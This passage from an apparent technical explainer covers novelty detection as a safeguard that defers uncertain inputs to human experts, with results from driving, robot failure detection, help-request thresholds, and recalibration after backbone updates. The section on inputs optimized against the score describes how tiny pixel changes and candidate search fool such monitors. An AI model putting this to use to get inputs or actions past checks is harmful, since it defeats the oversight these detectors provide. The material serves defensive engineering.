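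In simulated driving, vectors from the language model Mistral caught 95% of dangerous scenes at a 5% false-alarm rate, although this test used perfect object descriptions. CLIP image vectors caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. A Mahalanobis head on the car's own object detector caught 40% at a 13% false-alarm rate.

Distance is less reliable when a robot tries tasks it has never done. *SAFE* (2025) tested failure detectors on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Its distance scores compared each feature vector with vectors from both successful and failed runs, so they used more information than an ordinary novelty score. On tasks from the calibration data, the Mahalanobis version had an average AUROC of 0.80 and a small trained detector had 0.81. On new tasks, the Mahalanobis version fell to 0.67 and the trained detector to 0.78.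 Distance probably fell more because a new task changes the features whether or not the robot succeeds.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore don't use distance to decide when to ask. Their robot, R2-VLA, uses DINOv2 distances to find similar demonstrations, but a separate network predicts how far its next action will be from an expert's. The robot asks for help if this prediction exceeds a threshold, which the researchers choose by task outcomes:

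1. Run N trials with each of K candidate thresholds and count the failures, F.
2. Compute the chance of F or fewer failures if the true failure rate were exactly the maximum allowed.
3. Keep the thresholds for which this chance is at most δ/K, where δ is the accepted risk of approving any bad threshold.
4. Of these, use the one with the fewest requests for help.

With 100 trials, ten candidate thresholds, a maximum failure rate of 10% and δ = 0.1, a threshold passes only if three or fewer trials fail. In simulation, R2-VLA raised average task success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot without help. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the expert supplies the correct action whenever the robot asks.

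Such a guarantee doesn't make the underlying score informative. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) reports that some signals from inside a robot's controller failed because they measured the random changes used to generate candidate actions rather than the controller's uncertainty.

Robots can also ask for help too often. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot learned when to call another model, Astra. On one group of tasks, it called Astra in 38% of episodes, although it succeeded in 96% of trials when it continued alone from the point of the first call. On another group, it called in 16% of episodes and succeeded in 62.5% of trials when it continued alone, so it more often needed help when it called.

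### Inputs optimized against the score

Error rates measured on ordinary novel inputs do not apply to inputs that someone has designed to look familiar. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested this on a large ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. Fort changed each pixel of the novel images by at most 1/255 of its range, or one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The table gives AUROCs.

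| Score | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| CLIP similarity to class names | 0.95 | below 0.10 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the altered novel images usually scored as more familiar than real familiar ones. Small changes could also make familiar images score as novel, which could overload the experts with needless cases. Averaging several detectors, using lower-resolution images and using the relative distance made the scores more robust, but none removed the problem.

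The results show that detection can be good on average even when the upper bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits how far a tiny change to the input can move the features, doesn't hold. Ordinary images may rarely differ in the directions that the backbone stretches most, but an optimizer searches for those directions.

Selecting among many inputs can have a similar effect without changing any pixels. If each novel input has a 35.3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three independent inputs passes is 73%. A program that searches thousands of candidate designs for one with a high predicted quality and a low novelty score also tends to select cases in which the score is wrong, even though nobody intends it to. In such settings, a low novelty score should not be the only safeguard, and experts should also check a random sample of accepted inputs.

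### Recalibration after a backbone update

A threshold is valid only for the backbone and head that produced the scores. For the squared Mahalanobis distance on 768 independent normal features, the 95% threshold is about 833. If a new backbone has 1,024 such features, familiar inputs average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all of them would exceed the old threshold and be deferred, even after the user refits the head. If the user instead switched from the larger backbone to the smaller one and kept the old threshold of about 1,100, it would be more than eight standard deviations above the average familiar score, and most novel inputs might pass.

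After a backbone update, as after fine-tuning, the user has to refit the head, repeat the tests on novel data, and compute a new threshold from held-out inputs. This requires storing the original images or texts, because old feature vectors are not comparable with new ones. A new threshold restores the share of familiar inputs accepted, but the new backbone may still miss more novel inputs than the old one did. If a supplier can change the backbone without notice, the user can detect the change by running the same few inputs through it every day and comparing their features.

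Recalibration may also be necessary when the surroundings change but the backbone does not. When Sinha and colleagues calibrated the CLIP monitor only on driving routes without dangerous objects, its false-alarm rate on other routes rose from 5% to 57%. The new routes looked different but were not unusual in any important way. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a 57% false-alarm rate would mean deferring about 5,600 familiar inputs.

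A sudden rise in deferrals can mean either that more inputs are novel or that the threshold is out of date. The experts' verdicts on the deferred cases can show which. Recalibrating automatically on recent inputs is risky because they may include the novel ones. If 5% of the recalibration data are novel and have the highest scores, the new 95% threshold will lie just below those scores. The system will then accept every familiar input, as well as any novel input that scores no higher than the most unusual familiar one.
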